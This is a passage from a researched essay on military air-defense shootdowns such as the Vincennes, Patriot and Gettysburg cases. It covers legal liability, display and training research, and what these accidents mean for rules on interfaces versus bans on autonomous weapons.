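Justice William Brennan objected in his dissent that the government's approval might be "no more than a rubber stamp" from an official who never noticed the defect. The Navy's brief review of the Aegis specification lends his worry some support. The majority left some room for lawsuits. If an official orders a standard helicopter by model number, the government has not really chosen the design of the escape hatch, and the defense may fail. That exception could become more important if armed forces buy more software off the shelf.

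Families of service members have even fewer options, because American courts don't allow claims against the government for injuries in the course of military service. The relatives of Lieutenant White, the Navy pilot killed by a Patriot missile in 2003, could not have won damages from the Army by proving that it had trained its crews badly.

Relatives of people on Iran Air Flight 655 sued both the United States and the companies behind the Vincennes's equipment. In *Nejad v. United States* (1989), which involved 12 contractors, a federal district judge in California held that courts could not review how the Navy had carried out the president's decisions in the Gulf. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed in *Koohi v. United States* (1992), holding that courts can judge claims for damages from military operations. It still dismissed the families' suit, because Congress has not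 allowed claims arising from combat in time of war. The judges counted the fighting in the Gulf as war although nobody had declared it.

The Ninth Circuit gave three reasons why Congress would have wanted this rule. Fear of lawsuits might make people too cautious in battle. War harms countless innocent people, so it would make little sense to compensate only the victims of negligence. And few Americans would want to punish members of the armed forces for trying to save their own lives.

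These reasons apply much better to Captain Rogers than to the engineers who designed his displays. The engineers were in no danger and had years to make their decisions, and their being more careful would not have slowed anyone in battle. The court protected the companies for a different reason, holding that in wartime "no duty of reasonable care is owed" to people against whom the military directs force, and that the weapon's makers owed them none either.

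In support, the judges wrote that the airliner had "failed to communicate its civilian status" to the ship, but the plane's transponder had been sending a civilian code throughout the flight. The error probably didn't change the result, since the court also said that the government would have been immune even if the crew had shot down the plane deliberately. Because of that immunity, even perfect evidence of a design flaw would not have won the families' case, and no court ever examined whether the Aegis displays were defective.

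### Honest mistakes and war crimes

Criminal law is of little use in these cases because it depends on what people knew and intended. Under the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, the war crime of attacking civilians requires an intentional attack on them. Some other tribunals have accepted recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. The crew of the Vincennes thought they were shooting at a fighter, so on the usual account they neither intended to attack civilians nor acted recklessly.

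Commanders can be guilty of failing to prevent their subordinates' crimes, including some they should have known about. But this rule doesn't apply to a commander whose subordinates made an honest mistake, because there was no crime to prevent. Designers are even further from criminal liability, unless they knowingly helped someone commit a crime. The commanders who reportedly bypassed warnings about old intelligence before the Minab strike are closer to recklessness than anyone aboard the Vincennes, though a prosecutor would have to prove what they knew about that target.

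Iran had more success than the passengers' families. In 1989 it brought a case against the United States at the International Court of Justice, a case McCarthy (1991) analyzed in *U.S.S. Vincennes (CG 49) Shootdown of Iran Air Flight #655*. The two governments settled in 1996, before the court ruled. The United States agreed to pay $131.8 million, which also covered unrelated financial claims. Of this, $61.8 million was for the families of the 248 Iranians killed, an average of about $249,000 per victim. The rate was $300,000 for wage earners and $150,000 for the rest.

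The United States expressed regret but did not admit legal liability. The settlement therefore paid the families, eight years late, without an official finding about who was at fault or why the crew made the mistake.

### Learning without punishment

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former airline pilot, argues in his book *Just Culture* that punishing people for honest mistakes makes an organization more dangerous, because people stop reporting their mistakes. Reason had proposed a line between blameless errors and reckless acts. Dekker asks who gets to draw that line, since the people with the power to do so often have something to protect. He also points out that almost any risk looks reckless after a disaster. He would start by asking who has been hurt, what they need and who is obliged to provide it.

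A just culture could help with problems such as the unreported identification failures on the Gettysburg, since sailors might have spoken up sooner if reporting a fault were easy and carried no risk. But it works mainly among people who expect to keep working together. Iranian families had no place in the US Navy's conversations about its mistakes, and a software company's engineers may have none either. Officials who knowingly accept a danger on behalf of others could also exploit an approach meant for people who made honest mistakes.

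Civil aviation protects honest reporting by keeping safety inquiries apart from prosecutions. Under international rules, the only purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent other accidents. The US military often conducts two inquiries and lets witnesses speak in confidence in the safety inquiry, so that nobody can use their statements to discipline them. Witnesses have less reason to lie, but the public and the families may never see the most candid account of what went wrong. Separating the safety inquiry also doesn't ensure that the other inquiry looks beyond the crew.

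Thompson criticizes inquiries that avoid naming anyone. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 decided not to assign individual blame, and one of its chairmen later explained that naming senior officials would have destroyed the commission's credibility. Thompson understands this reasoning but thinks the decision had a serious drawback, because future officials learn less from a report that leaves out who made the important decisions. His criticism is fair when those decisions were deliberate, but it is less persuasive for an operator's slip, because the next designer learns nothing from the name of the person who pressed the wrong button.

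### Duties assigned in advance

Thompson proposes making particular people responsible for an organization's design before anything goes wrong. They would look for structural weaknesses and correct them or recommend corrections. If they neglected this duty, everyone would know whom to blame, even for a disaster with many causes. Thompson wants these overseers to be independent and well informed, but admits that these requirements conflict, because the people who know most about an organization usually depend on it.

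For a weapon, such an overseer might have to certify that crews had been tested on the computer's known errors, and record who had accepted any errors that remained. This would have been useful in 2006, when the evaluator of Patriot's new software had no power over training. A signed record would at least have shown which officer decided to go ahead.

The overseer could become another crumple zone. Someone who must sign for the safety of a system but has no power to delay it will take the blame for other people's decisions. Assigning duties in advance also does nothing for people who have already died, or for those a weapon kills 20 years later, when the responsible official has retired and soldiers are using the equipment in ways nobody planned.

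### Making the state pay

A government can be legally responsible for what its forces do even if no individual is guilty of a crime. This avoids having to work out which individual was to blame, because the officials who bought the system, the trainers and the missile crew all acted for the same state. But under international law, a state is generally responsible only if it broke a rule. A reasonable mistake in identifying a target may not break one, and if a crew took every precaution feasible with their equipment, a poor display might even count in the state's favor. Victims also usually need their own government to bring the claim, in a court that both states accept.

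Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, has proposed closing part of this gap with "war torts." A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation. In a 2016 article, she argued that an autonomous weapon could cause a grave violation of the laws of war without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, and that the state using it should then have to pay. In 2022, she broadened the proposal to have states compensate civilians for harm in war even when the attack was lawful.

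War torts would meet the Ninth Circuit's objection to singling out a few victims, because civilians would not have to prove that negligence, rather than the ordinary violence of war, had harmed them. A state that had to pay for every mistaken attack would also have a financial reason to buy displays that prevented some of them, though the strength of that reason would depend on the sums. The $61.8 million for the Iranian families was perhaps 6 percent of the price of a roughly billion-dollar cruiser like the Vincennes. If a navy expects to make such a payment once in several decades, the expense will hardly affect which software it buys.

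States would have to agree to the system Crootof proposes, and those that fight most often have the least to gain from it. Families would not learn from payment alone who had made the mistake, so they would still need an inquiry with access to the design records. Because the proposal is for civilians, it would leave out the families of the two Tornado airmen and of Lieutenant White.

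## What would better design look like, and does it work?

Better design would let a crew see how an aircraft is moving, why the computer has classified it as a threat, and what will happen when they give an order. In a Navy experiment, officers with improved displays noticed important contacts sooner and were more likely to defend their ships in time. The experiment did not show that better displays stop crews from shooting down the wrong aircraft. When the Army changed Patriot's software and command post after 2003, the old errors came back in testing.

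### Five changes and their risks

The accidents suggest five changes to equipment and training, and each could cause trouble of its own.

| Change | Error it might prevent | New risk |
|---|---|---|
| More points at which operators can steer an automatic engagement | An order to get ready launches a missile (Patriot, 2003) | Extra steps when seconds matter |
| Displays of trends and conflicting evidence | A crew believes that a climbing airliner is diving (Vincennes, 1988) | Clutter, or a trend calculated from poor radar data |
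| Alerts when a track's label or number changes, or the system's mode does | A crew acts on an old track number or a mistaken idea of the mode | So many alerts that people dismiss them |
| A separate source of identification | A failed IFF makes a friendly jet look hostile (Gettysburg, 2024) | The second source may be late, jammed or wrong |
| Training on hard, unscripted cases | A crew accepts a label they should have questioned | Hesitation over real missiles |

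Hawley calls the first item "decision leverage points" and considers their absence the main problem with Patriot's automatic mode. Commanders improvised one in 2003 when they put the launchers on standby. A properly designed version would separate readying a launcher from firing it. When a launcher returned to ready, the system would hold any shot it had already selected until an operator confirmed it. If Hawley is right about what the tactical director meant, this would probably have saved Lieutenant White, with a delay of a second or two. But that is an inference from one accident that nobody can rerun.

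### What the Navy built after the Vincennes

There is more evidence about displays. After the Stark was attacked and the Vincennes shot down the airliner, the Navy started a research program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Its researchers first watched experienced officers handle crowded, ambiguous situations in a simulator with standard displays.

*Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Decision Support System* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) lists the resulting errors. Officers confused similar track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033, and misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Some kept their first judgment of a contact throughout the scenario, regardless of new information. Investigators had suspected all three errors on the Vincennes, and other experienced officers made them here without being under fire. This is good evidence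 that the ship's crew were not unusually careless. The evidence would be stronger if the paper gave counts, and if the researchers had not known about the Vincennes when they wrote the scenarios and chose what to look for.

The program also studied how officers make sense of what they see. In 87 percent of the information exchanges involved in assessing a situation, officers matched events to something they had met before. In another 12 percent, they built a story to explain evidence that did not fit a familiar pattern. The designers made displays for both kinds of thinking.

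A display designed for quick recognition plotted each aircraft's altitude against its distance from the ship and replayed its path whenever an officer selected it. Iran Air Flight 655 would have appeared on it as a line rising toward the Vincennes. A revised version added an arrow showing whether the aircraft was climbing, level or descending, about 20 years after Matt Jaffe argued for a similar indicator on Aegis.

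Whether an aircraft is climbing or descending matters most when its altitude alone is ambiguous. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) explains that officers generally don't regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as a threat and are more suspicious of one below 10,000. Between those heights, they need other clues. Flight 655 was in that range for roughly its last minute.

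For puzzling cases, another display listed the evidence for and against treating a contact as a threat, along with the assumptions an officer would have to make to believe it was one. On the Vincennes, it might have listed the plane's departure from a military airfield and its silence as evidence of a threat, and its civilian code and its climb as evidence against. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, expected this to counter the habit of noticing only evidence that supports a first guess.

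Most of the errors the researchers recorded were omissions, such as failing to take a defensive measure in time. The designers therefore drew each planned response as a bar showing the earliest and latest times it would work, and used color to mark the responses the crew had already carried out.

The designers also decided to describe the situation rather than simply tell officers what to do. Officers in early trials had wanted to see the raw data before deciding to fire, and the designers kept it available.

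### What the experiment measured

Eight expert teams, each centered on a captain and a tactical action officer, tried an early version of the displays. Each team played four simulated peacekeeping scenarios with many ambiguous contacts, two with its usual equipment and two with the new displays added. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favor either setup.

| Measure | Result with the new displays |
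|---|---|
| Important contacts identified early and midway through a scenario | Significantly more |
| Important contacts identified late in a scenario | No clear difference |
| Timely defensive actions against imminent threats | Significantly more |
| Contacts warned or lit up with a targeting radar | No difference |
| Spoken exchanges of basic sensor data | Significantly fewer |

The drop in spoken exchanges is especially relevant to the Vincennes, where a false report spread by word of mouth. With the new displays, a smaller share of the teams' requests for clarification was about speed and altitude. Officers who can read an aircraft's altitude history themselves have less need to rely on a colleague's account of it.

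The researchers did not report how often teams fired on friendly or neutral aircraft, the error that had prompted much of the work. Officers thought the display of evidence for and against would help prevent such mistakes, but that was their opinion. The measured gains were in noticing threats and defending the ship, and a display could improve both without making a crew less likely to shoot down an airliner.

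The result for warnings is also hard to interpret. The researchers had predicted that better-informed crews would delay provocative actions. When the number of contacts warned did not change, they suggested that warnings might be a poor measure, since a confident captain could reasonably hold back. This may be true, but the same explanation would fit several outcomes, so the result is weak evidence that the displays helped.

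The experiment didn't isolate which displays helped, so it provides little evidence about the value of a trend arrow by itself. The teams had extra screens as well as better ones, and the people who tested the system had helped design it, although they did report its failures. One display used colored squares to compare a contact with the typical features of a threat. Officers disliked it and didn't use it as intended, so the designers dropped it. Officers also found the list of alerts among the hardest parts to use, so adding more alerts may not solve mode confusion.

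### From the laboratory to the ship

The program's last experiment tried to combine displays with training. Johnston, Paris and Smith write in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* that each had improved performance under stress when tested separately. They planned to compare eight six-person teams that had both with eight that had neither. The program's full training would have taken about 12½ hours, so the researchers cut it to about 5½ to fit the Navy school's schedule.

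If the first group did better, the comparison could not show whether the displays or the training was the cause. By June 1999, four teams had completed the main experiment. Five more had used the displays without the training, mainly to help the researchers refine their procedure.

The training dealt with conflicts that no display can remove. In one example, the rules of engagement forbid a crew from warning an approaching aircraft until it has left its own country's airspace. In confined waters such as the Persian Gulf, the aircraft may be close enough to fire before it leaves that airspace. Instructors could replay the scenario on the new displays, pause at that moment and ask the team how they would handle it next time.

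The displays were still prototypes in 1998, and it is unclear how many ever reached ships. That year, Morrison, Kelly and colleagues wrote in *Implications of Decision Making Research for Decision Support and Displays* that "significant work" remained on how to design such systems and train their users. Schmorrow, a Navy lieutenant, was also still recommending fixes to the system in *A Benchmark Usability Study of the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*. Training may have been easier to introduce, because a ship can adopt a course without replacing its consoles. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris describe a self-paced trainer based on the program's findings, which they developed as the Navy was trying to do more of its training on board.

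### A second opinion on whose aircraft it is

Even an excellent display can only show the information it receives. If a friendly jet's transponder is broken, a display that lists evidence will show that the jet didn't reply, and the crew may count that against it. Morrison and colleagues suggested sending a friendly aircraft to look at a doubtful contact. This provides independent evidence, but that evidence can be wrong. In 1994, F-15 pilots over Iraq looked at two American helicopters and mistook them for Iraqi ones.

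The Army has tried to give missile crews a wider view by connecting their equipment. Its new Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) lets a Patriot unit use tracks from other kinds of radar as well as its own. With data from a different type of radar, or from one at another angle, a crew might have recognized that the missile over Karbala was a phantom. IBCS had serious software trouble in a 2016 test with soldiers, but the Army approved it for full production in 2023 after further testing. The tests that the Army has publicized are mostly interceptions of drones and missiles, which provide little evidence of how often a crew would fire on friendly aircraft. A crew that comes to depend on the shared picture may also be worse off than before when the network fails.

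### Patriot's second chance

The Army's first major attempt to correct Patriot after 2003 combined new software, Post-Deployment Build 6, with a new way of organizing personnel. Until then, two soldiers in a battery's control van could be left to decide whether to fire. Inside the battalion's command post, the Army created a Fire Coordination Center, which Hawley compares to the combat information center of an Aegis cruiser. If the change worked, the center's larger team would take over the decision to fire.

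The new center had to give its crew a better understanding of the air battle, fast enough to stop a ballistic missile. These goals conflicted because moving a decision to a bigger room adds people who might notice an error but also adds conversations, which take time. The comparison with Aegis is not entirely reassuring either, since the Vincennes had a well-staffed combat information center and the crew's false report still spread within it.

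Before the 2006 test, Hawley's team warned that the soldiers were not ready. The unit was completing its training events without reaching the required performance, and it spent too little time practicing air battles. During the test, crews sometimes lost their network connection and again fired on friendly aircraft in the simulated battles.

These results don't prove that the new design was bad. Hawley pointed out that the crews were so poorly prepared that nobody could tell how a well-trained crew would have done with the software and the command post. But the Army would be sending the equipment to soldiers with about the same training, so a design that works only for better-trained crews would not solve the problem, even if it worked in a laboratory.

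The Army then planned better preparation for tests of later software and began to revise its courses. The Defense Science Board had asked for practice on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Hawley and colleagues distinguished training for routine operations, when the equipment behaves as it should, from training to adapt when it doesn't. They thought crews needed the routine training as a foundation for learning to adapt, and named short training, frequent job changes and weak motivation as the main obstacles.

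Errors like those of 2003 were still appearing in tests in 2017. Hawley wrote that year that a Patriot with an inadequately trained crew was in practice fully automated, whatever mode it was in. He was also no longer sure what adequate training would be, because he doubted that people could reliably supervise such a system at all. The Air Force still had to authorize every Patriot shot. This restriction had outlasted the war that led to it, which suggests that commanders were relying more on keeping the decision away from Patriot crews than on a redesigned Patriot.

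### What an interface rule can require

Civil aviation has turned much of the idea of design-induced error into law. European regulators adopted rule 25.1302 for large airliners in the 2000s, and the US Federal Aviation Administration issued its own version in 2013. Under the rule, an aircraft maker must show that qualified, trained pilots can safely perform every task its cockpit equipment requires of them. Controls and information must be clear and suited to the urgency of the task. The equipment must behave predictably, show pilots the effects of their actions where safety depends on it, and let them intervene. As far as practicable, it must also help them manage the errors its makers can reasonably expect.

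Under that last requirement, mistakes by competent pilots are a normal condition that a design has to withstand, like turbulence. The rule excludes recklessness, malice and lapses in flying skill, so designers are not answerable for everything a pilot does. To comply, a manufacturer lists the pilots' tasks, looks for new or complicated features, and tests pilots in simulators to see where they make mistakes. The window that showed "-33" for one kind of descent and "-3.3" for another would have had trouble passing these tests.

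Such a rule would have forced somebody to test whether Patriot operators could catch the computer's labeling errors. The Army assumed for 20 years that they could. But the rule has force in aviation partly because an outside regulator can refuse to certify an airliner, whereas the Pentagon itself buys weapons, tests them and decides whether they are good enough. It is also hard to measure how many accidents the rule has prevented, because it applies mainly to new designs and flying was already becoming safer.

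The US military has had a human engineering standard, MIL-STD-1472, since the 1960s. It sets detailed design criteria for controls, displays, labels and workspaces, among other things, and contractors must follow it when their contract requires it. The narrow reviews of Patriot that Hawley criticized concentrated on what he called "1472 issues", such as symbols and switches. A launcher control can be the right size, clearly labeled and easy to reach, and still fire a missile when the crew only wants to get ready.

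Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, addresses the problem more directly. Its January 2023 version requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, show them the system's status transparently, and give clear procedures for turning functions on and off. The directive also requires rigorous checks of hardware and software and realistic tests, including some against an enemy who adapts. After a software change, testers must check that the safety features still work.

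Patriot's setup on the night of the F/A-18 shootdown would probably have failed the directive's requirement for clear procedures. But the directive sets no maximum error rate for crews and no minimum time for a decision. A program office could conclude that "trained operators" understand an interface even though the Army assigns people with less training to use it. Hawley saw a similar problem with an older requirement for "positive human control" over missile defenses, which nobody defined clearly. Officials treated it as met if there was "a warm body at the system's control station".

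### Certifying a weapon before buying it

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed firmer rules in April 2026, when it still described the 2023 directive as current policy. It wants Congress to require military AI systems to pass certification before the government awards a contract. The supplier would have to show, among other things, that the system is robust and that people can oversee it and understand its output.

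Each system would come with a "model card", a standard document describing its training data and any known gaps, the conditions in which it was validated, how it fails, and what it should not be used for. As an example of a gap, ARI cites Maven, whose image recognition was trained mainly on Middle Eastern scenes and did poorly in Ukraine until its developers added images from there.

A similar card for Patriot could have told crews in 2003 that the computer sometimes mistook aircraft for missiles. But the Army already knew this from its own tests. The card would have helped only if somebody had included it in training and given crews a way to act on it.

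Certification before the contract may also come too early. A government can test a finished product before buying it, but when it pays a company to develop a new missile system, there may be nothing to test yet. Hawley thinks developers often have to find out by trial and error, once there is a prototype, whether people and automation work well together. It would make more sense to repeat the certification at each stage, especially before soldiers receive the weapon. A certificate awarded at the start could become another reason to dismiss later problems.

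ARI also wants the law to give a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive this minimum if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that must respond immediately would be exempt. ARI bases the figure partly on a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, and reports that people need at least three seconds to grasp a situation and gain little after about seven. But it also argues that an operator with ten seconds or less cannot work through a recommendation and override it, so by its own reasoning five seconds looks too short.

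The five-second minimum would have changed little in the accidents described here. Captain Rogers had several minutes, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado may have had more than five seconds even by the shorter estimate. Patriot might also qualify for the exemption. Judgment takes time, but these crews also needed accurate information and a reason to doubt what they had been told.

### When checking takes too long

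Every extra check takes time, and in a mass attack there may not be enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 missiles arrive within two minutes and a single operator must approve each shot. At 15 seconds per missile, the operator can deal with only eight of the 30. At five seconds, the operator still can't get to six of them. More operators would help, but coordinating to avoid firing at the same targets would also take time.

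Hawley, who has spent much of his career warning about Patriot's automatic mode, accepts that such an attack requires it. He worries that operators who trust the computer too little will hold on to decisions they can't make fast enough. People on the ground would then die because of a safeguard meant to protect people in the air. The directive also exempts some supervised weapons from the special senior review that other autonomous weapons need, if they defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks.

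Good displays can ease this conflict, since the TADMUS teams took defensive action sooner when they had better information. A system could also save its operators' attention by firing automatically at unmistakable missiles and referring only doubtful targets to them. That works only if the computer can identify the doubtful ones, and in 2003 Patriot's criteria classified a descending Tornado jet as a missile rather than as a doubtful case.

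The remaining option is to have crews check carefully on ordinary days and switch the system to automatic when a mass attack begins. Somebody then has to recognize the attack in time, make the switch, and remember to switch back when many aircraft are returning. Everyone else giving orders has to know which mode the system is in, or it risks the same mode confusion that may have killed Lieutenant White.

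## Does the reading favor regulating interfaces over banning autonomous weapons?

Explaining shootdowns as design-induced error is a good argument for regulating interfaces but a weak one against banning autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. People supervised the weapons in all the air-defense accidents from the Vincennes to the Gettysburg, so the accidents are evidence that supervision can fail, but they provide no evidence about what happens when nobody supervises. Some people conclude from these accidents that the law should require better displays and training, while others conclude that it should forbid any weapon whose crew cannot really supervise it.

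### The argument for regulation

Someone who prefers regulation to a ban can argue as follows:

1. Crews destroyed the wrong aircraft because designers, trainers and commanders had combined people and automation badly.
2. Better interfaces, training and procedures would make these errors rarer.
3. A ban on weapons without human control would not have covered Patriot or Aegis, because people supervised both.
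4. Rules on interfaces and training would therefore prevent more deaths than a ban.

The argument is appealing partly because it deals with weapons that armed forces already have. In 2021, Bode and Watts gave only one possible example of a fully autonomous weapon, the Harpy, an Israeli drone that searches for radars and dives into them. That appeal has since weakened. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) mentions growing reports that armed forces are using autonomous weapons in battle.

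The claim that poor combinations of people and automation cause accidents fits Patriot best. It explains less about the Vincennes, where an officer reported a descent that his own readout contradicted, or about the Gettysburg, whose identification equipment was faulty. The accidents behind the claim also all involved weapons with human operators, so they can't show how dangerous weapons would be without them. In 2003, officers of a Patriot battery chose not to fire when their screen showed 15 false missiles at once, but a weapon acting alone might have launched at all of them.

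The evidence that rules would help is mixed. A rule could remove a particular design flaw, such as a "ready" order that launches a missile. It is much less clear that a rule could make people dependable supervisors, since fratricides continued in tests after the Army changed Patriot's software. Bode and Watts consider rigorous training necessary but "not a panacea".

### Would a ban have covered Patriot and Aegis?

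Whether a ban would have covered these weapons depends on its wording. A ban on only unsupervised weapons would have covered neither. Bode and Watts cite Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign for a treaty, which explained in 2020 why it did not object to defenses such as Israel's Iron Dome and the American Phalanx gun. It said that these defenses work within tight limits, that people can override them, and that they "target munitions rather than people". The Patriot accidents undermine the last reason, because a weapon designed to attack only missiles will attack people whenever its computer mistakes an aircraft for a missile.

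In September 2026, a group of government experts meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon, agreed on a broader definition. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with deadly results and without intervention by its operator. Aurel Sari notes in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the emphasis on capability makes the definition very broad.

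The group's chair confirmed this on the last day, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. He said that only a weapon's capabilities counted, not its purpose or main function. He also said that a weapon still falls under the definition if people choose a class of targets and the weapon selects which objects in that class to attack. Patriot works this way when its crew sets it to engage ballistic missiles automatically. Patriot and Aegis therefore probably qualify, even when their crews use a more manual mode. But the experts left the definition open to change, so states could still agree to exempt air defenses.

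Qualifying as an autonomous weapon would not have made Patriot illegal. The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (2025) would forbid the use of autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war, or whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as that law requires. States could use the rest, subject to various measures of human control. A ban would therefore probably have left Patriot in service, as the argument for regulation holds, but that argument wrongly assumes that a treaty containing a ban would not have covered Patriot.

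The law of war is also poorly suited to preventing fratricide, because it mainly protects civilians and enemies who can no longer fight. A treaty based on it would be much more relevant to Iran Air Flight 655 than to the Tornado.

A ban on autonomous weapons could still be useful even if it would not have prevented the Patriot accidents, just as a law against drunk driving is useful even though it doesn't prevent crashes caused by bad brakes. Showing that interface rules would save more lives than a ban would require an estimate of how many people unsupervised weapons would kill, and the history of air defense doesn't provide one.

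### A supervisor for show

Hawley came to think that people can't reasonably be expected to supervise complex automation reliably. If he is right, a law that requires a human supervisor may produce only the appearance of control. A government could comply by putting a person at the console, even though that person couldn't catch most of the computer's mistakes. The weapon would then behave almost as it would alone, but there would be an operator to blame when it killed the wrong people.

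This is a serious objection to relying on interface rules, but its strength depends on how badly people supervise. An operator who catches six out of ten false alarms is providing real supervision, but one who has five seconds and no evidence except the computer's own label may not be.

Bode and Watts used this problem to argue for binding limits. They cataloged the automated features of 28 air-defense systems and studied several failures in detail, including the Patriot fratricides and the 2014 shootdown of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine. They examined how these weapons had affected "meaningful human control", a phrase the British organization Article 36 introduced in 2013. Definitions vary, but they generally require people to have enough understanding, time and power to decide on the use of force. Someone who presses a button because a computer prompts them to, without understanding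 the situation, does not have such control.

They argue that human control over air defenses has become meaningless because the systems are too fast and complex for crews to deliberate, and because each new piece of automation has left people with a little less to decide. To measure the loss, they adapt five levels of control from the robotics professor Noel Sharkey. At the highest level, people deliberate about a particular target before starting an attack. At the second, they choose from a list of targets that a program suggests. At the third, they approve a target the program has chosen, and at the fourth, they have a limited time to veto it. At the lowest level, the program attacks without them.

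Bode and Watts think approval and veto can become the same in practice, because a crew who must approve a shot within seconds can do little more than object or go along. This goes a little too far, since a weapon that needs approval doesn't fire if the crew freeze, and that could have saved the F/A-18 over Karbala.

Bode and Watts also argue that decades of using such weapons have created an unspoken norm: governments have come to treat a minimal role for the operator as normal, while their diplomats discuss how much control the law should require. Such a norm is hard to test because researchers have to infer it from what armed forces do. The campaigners' exemption for Iron Dome and Phalanx is some evidence for it, but they may have exempted them only because these weapons seldom endanger civilians. Bode and Watts chose their detailed cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases can't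 show how often crews exercise real control.

The paper draws on this history to argue that international law should impose three conditions. Operators must understand how the system chooses targets, including its known weaknesses. They must also understand the situation around them and be able to question the machine's choice instead of trusting it. In addition, they should be able to abort an attack.

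The crew that shot down the Tornado met none of the three conditions, but better training, communications and displays might have allowed it to meet all three. Bode and Watts's conditions are therefore close to what a supporter of interface rules would want. But Bode and Watts would forbid an armed force that cannot meet the conditions from using the weapon that way, whereas a weaker rule would let it carry on after improving the screen as far as practicable.

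### How much time can the law guarantee?

Sometimes no display can meet these conditions, because the crew have too little time to question anything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a radar recognizes an incoming missile 60 kilometers away. The missile covers 1.5 kilometers a second, and the battery has to hit it at least 15 kilometers out. The missile reaches that point in 30 seconds. If the interceptor needs 15 seconds to get there, the crew have 15 seconds to decide whether to fire.

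A law that guaranteed the crew 30 seconds to decide would require a radar that could recognize the missile at 82.5 kilometers, so the law would partly regulate radars and where to put them. A government that couldn't extend its radar coverage would have to give up either the guarantee or the defense against the missile.

A strict reading of the three conditions would probably outlaw Phalanx, which shoots at missiles in the last seconds before they hit a ship. Manufacturers had built more than 850 of these guns for over 20 countries by 2017, according to Bode and Watts. Many governments would therefore resist. Defenders of such weapons can reply that people control them beforehand by deciding where and when to switch them on and what they may shoot at. Bode and Watts accept that these limits help but don't want them to outweigh control at the moment of firing.

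The accidents support Bode and Watts's argument more strongly for crowded airspace than for the open ocean. A captain with no friendly aircraft or airliners nearby can make a real decision to let a gun fire at anything fast and low. That decision means much less under a commercial air route, or with thousands of coalition flights overhead.

Despite his doubts about supervision, Hawley accepts automatic engagement against a mass missile attack, provided that crews are experts and can influence the system at more points. Paul Scharre, a defense analyst who helped write the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, also accepts supervised automatic defenses. He emphasizes how much damage a weapon could do before someone stopped it. By this measure, one battery with a few missiles is less worrying than hundreds of linked weapons that share the same software fault. The Patriot crews who refused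 to fire at false missiles are evidence against removing supervisors altogether, which others favor because supervisors add so little.

### What would each proposal require?

The expert group's draft of December 2025 included several ideas from research on human error. Under the draft, states should provide "Understandable human-machine interfaces", instructions, and training that covers a weapon's capabilities and limitations. They should also try to prevent automation bias. But these provisions use "should" rather than "must", and the draft contains no test of whether an interface is understandable.

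In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, concentrates instead on what autonomous weapons may attack. It wants to ban those that target people and restrict the others to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. It reasons that a bus carrying soldiers may be carrying civilians again by the time a weapon strikes, while a tank remains a military object.

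This restriction addresses a risk that was not the main one in air defense. A missile is military by nature and therefore a lawful kind of target, but what Patriot targeted was not a missile. The ICRC's demands for realistic testing and predictable functions address that problem more directly.

In its statement to the September session, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch also asked for a ban on weapons that target people. It wanted the text to keep its limits on where, for how long and how often a weapon may attack, and its requirement that people be able to deactivate the weapon.

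| Proposal | Interfaces | Training | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bode and Watts | Operators must be able to question the machine's choice | Necessary, including known weaknesses, but not sufficient | No figure |
| GGE on LAWS, December 2025 draft | Should be understandable | Should cover capabilities and limitations | No figure; timely deactivation |
| ICRC | Not mentioned; functions must be explainable | Not mentioned; realistic testing | Not mentioned |
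| Human Rights Watch | Not mentioned; systems must be explainable | Not mentioned | Limits how long a weapon operates, not how fast people must decide |
| United States, Directive 3000.09 | Must be easy for trained operators to understand | Required, but with no maximum error rate | No figure |

Stop Killer Robots, one of the leading campaigns for a treaty, paid more attention to operators and also supports interface rules. Its *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed the draft's provisions on interfaces and training as a way to help users understand how a weapon works. Its *Box IV* (2026) warned that automation bias threatens human control and asked for changes that would make the draft's safeguards obligatory.

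In a 2022 study of human-machine interfaces, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research expected both interfaces and training to become more complicated. Weapons that keep learning after delivery would need new kinds of training, because operators have to keep updating their understanding of the system and know how far to trust it. This is a problem for any rule that relies on testing an interface once, because a display that was clear in the test could mislead a crew after the software behind it changes.

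None of these proposals sets a minimum time to decide. ARI proposed five seconds for American law, which could at least be checked, even if it is too short.

### "Can be understood"

Article 36 (2025) had complained that an earlier version of the UN text lacked a clear requirement for users to understand a weapon and its likely effects. The December draft partly addressed this, since states were to ensure that people understood a weapon's capabilities and limitations.

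The chair then weakened it. On 3 September 2026 he told delegates that understanding was difficult to ensure, so his revised draft would instead ensure that a weapon "can be understood", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The change makes sense as drafting, because no government can guarantee that an operator understands a weapon. But Patriot would have passed the weaker test, because anyone with the Army's test reports could have understood the labeling errors that its crews never learned about.

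A government could comply with a stricter rule by testing crews on a weapon's known errors and barring those who fail from operating it. It would not need to know what crew members are thinking.

### The talks in September and November 2026

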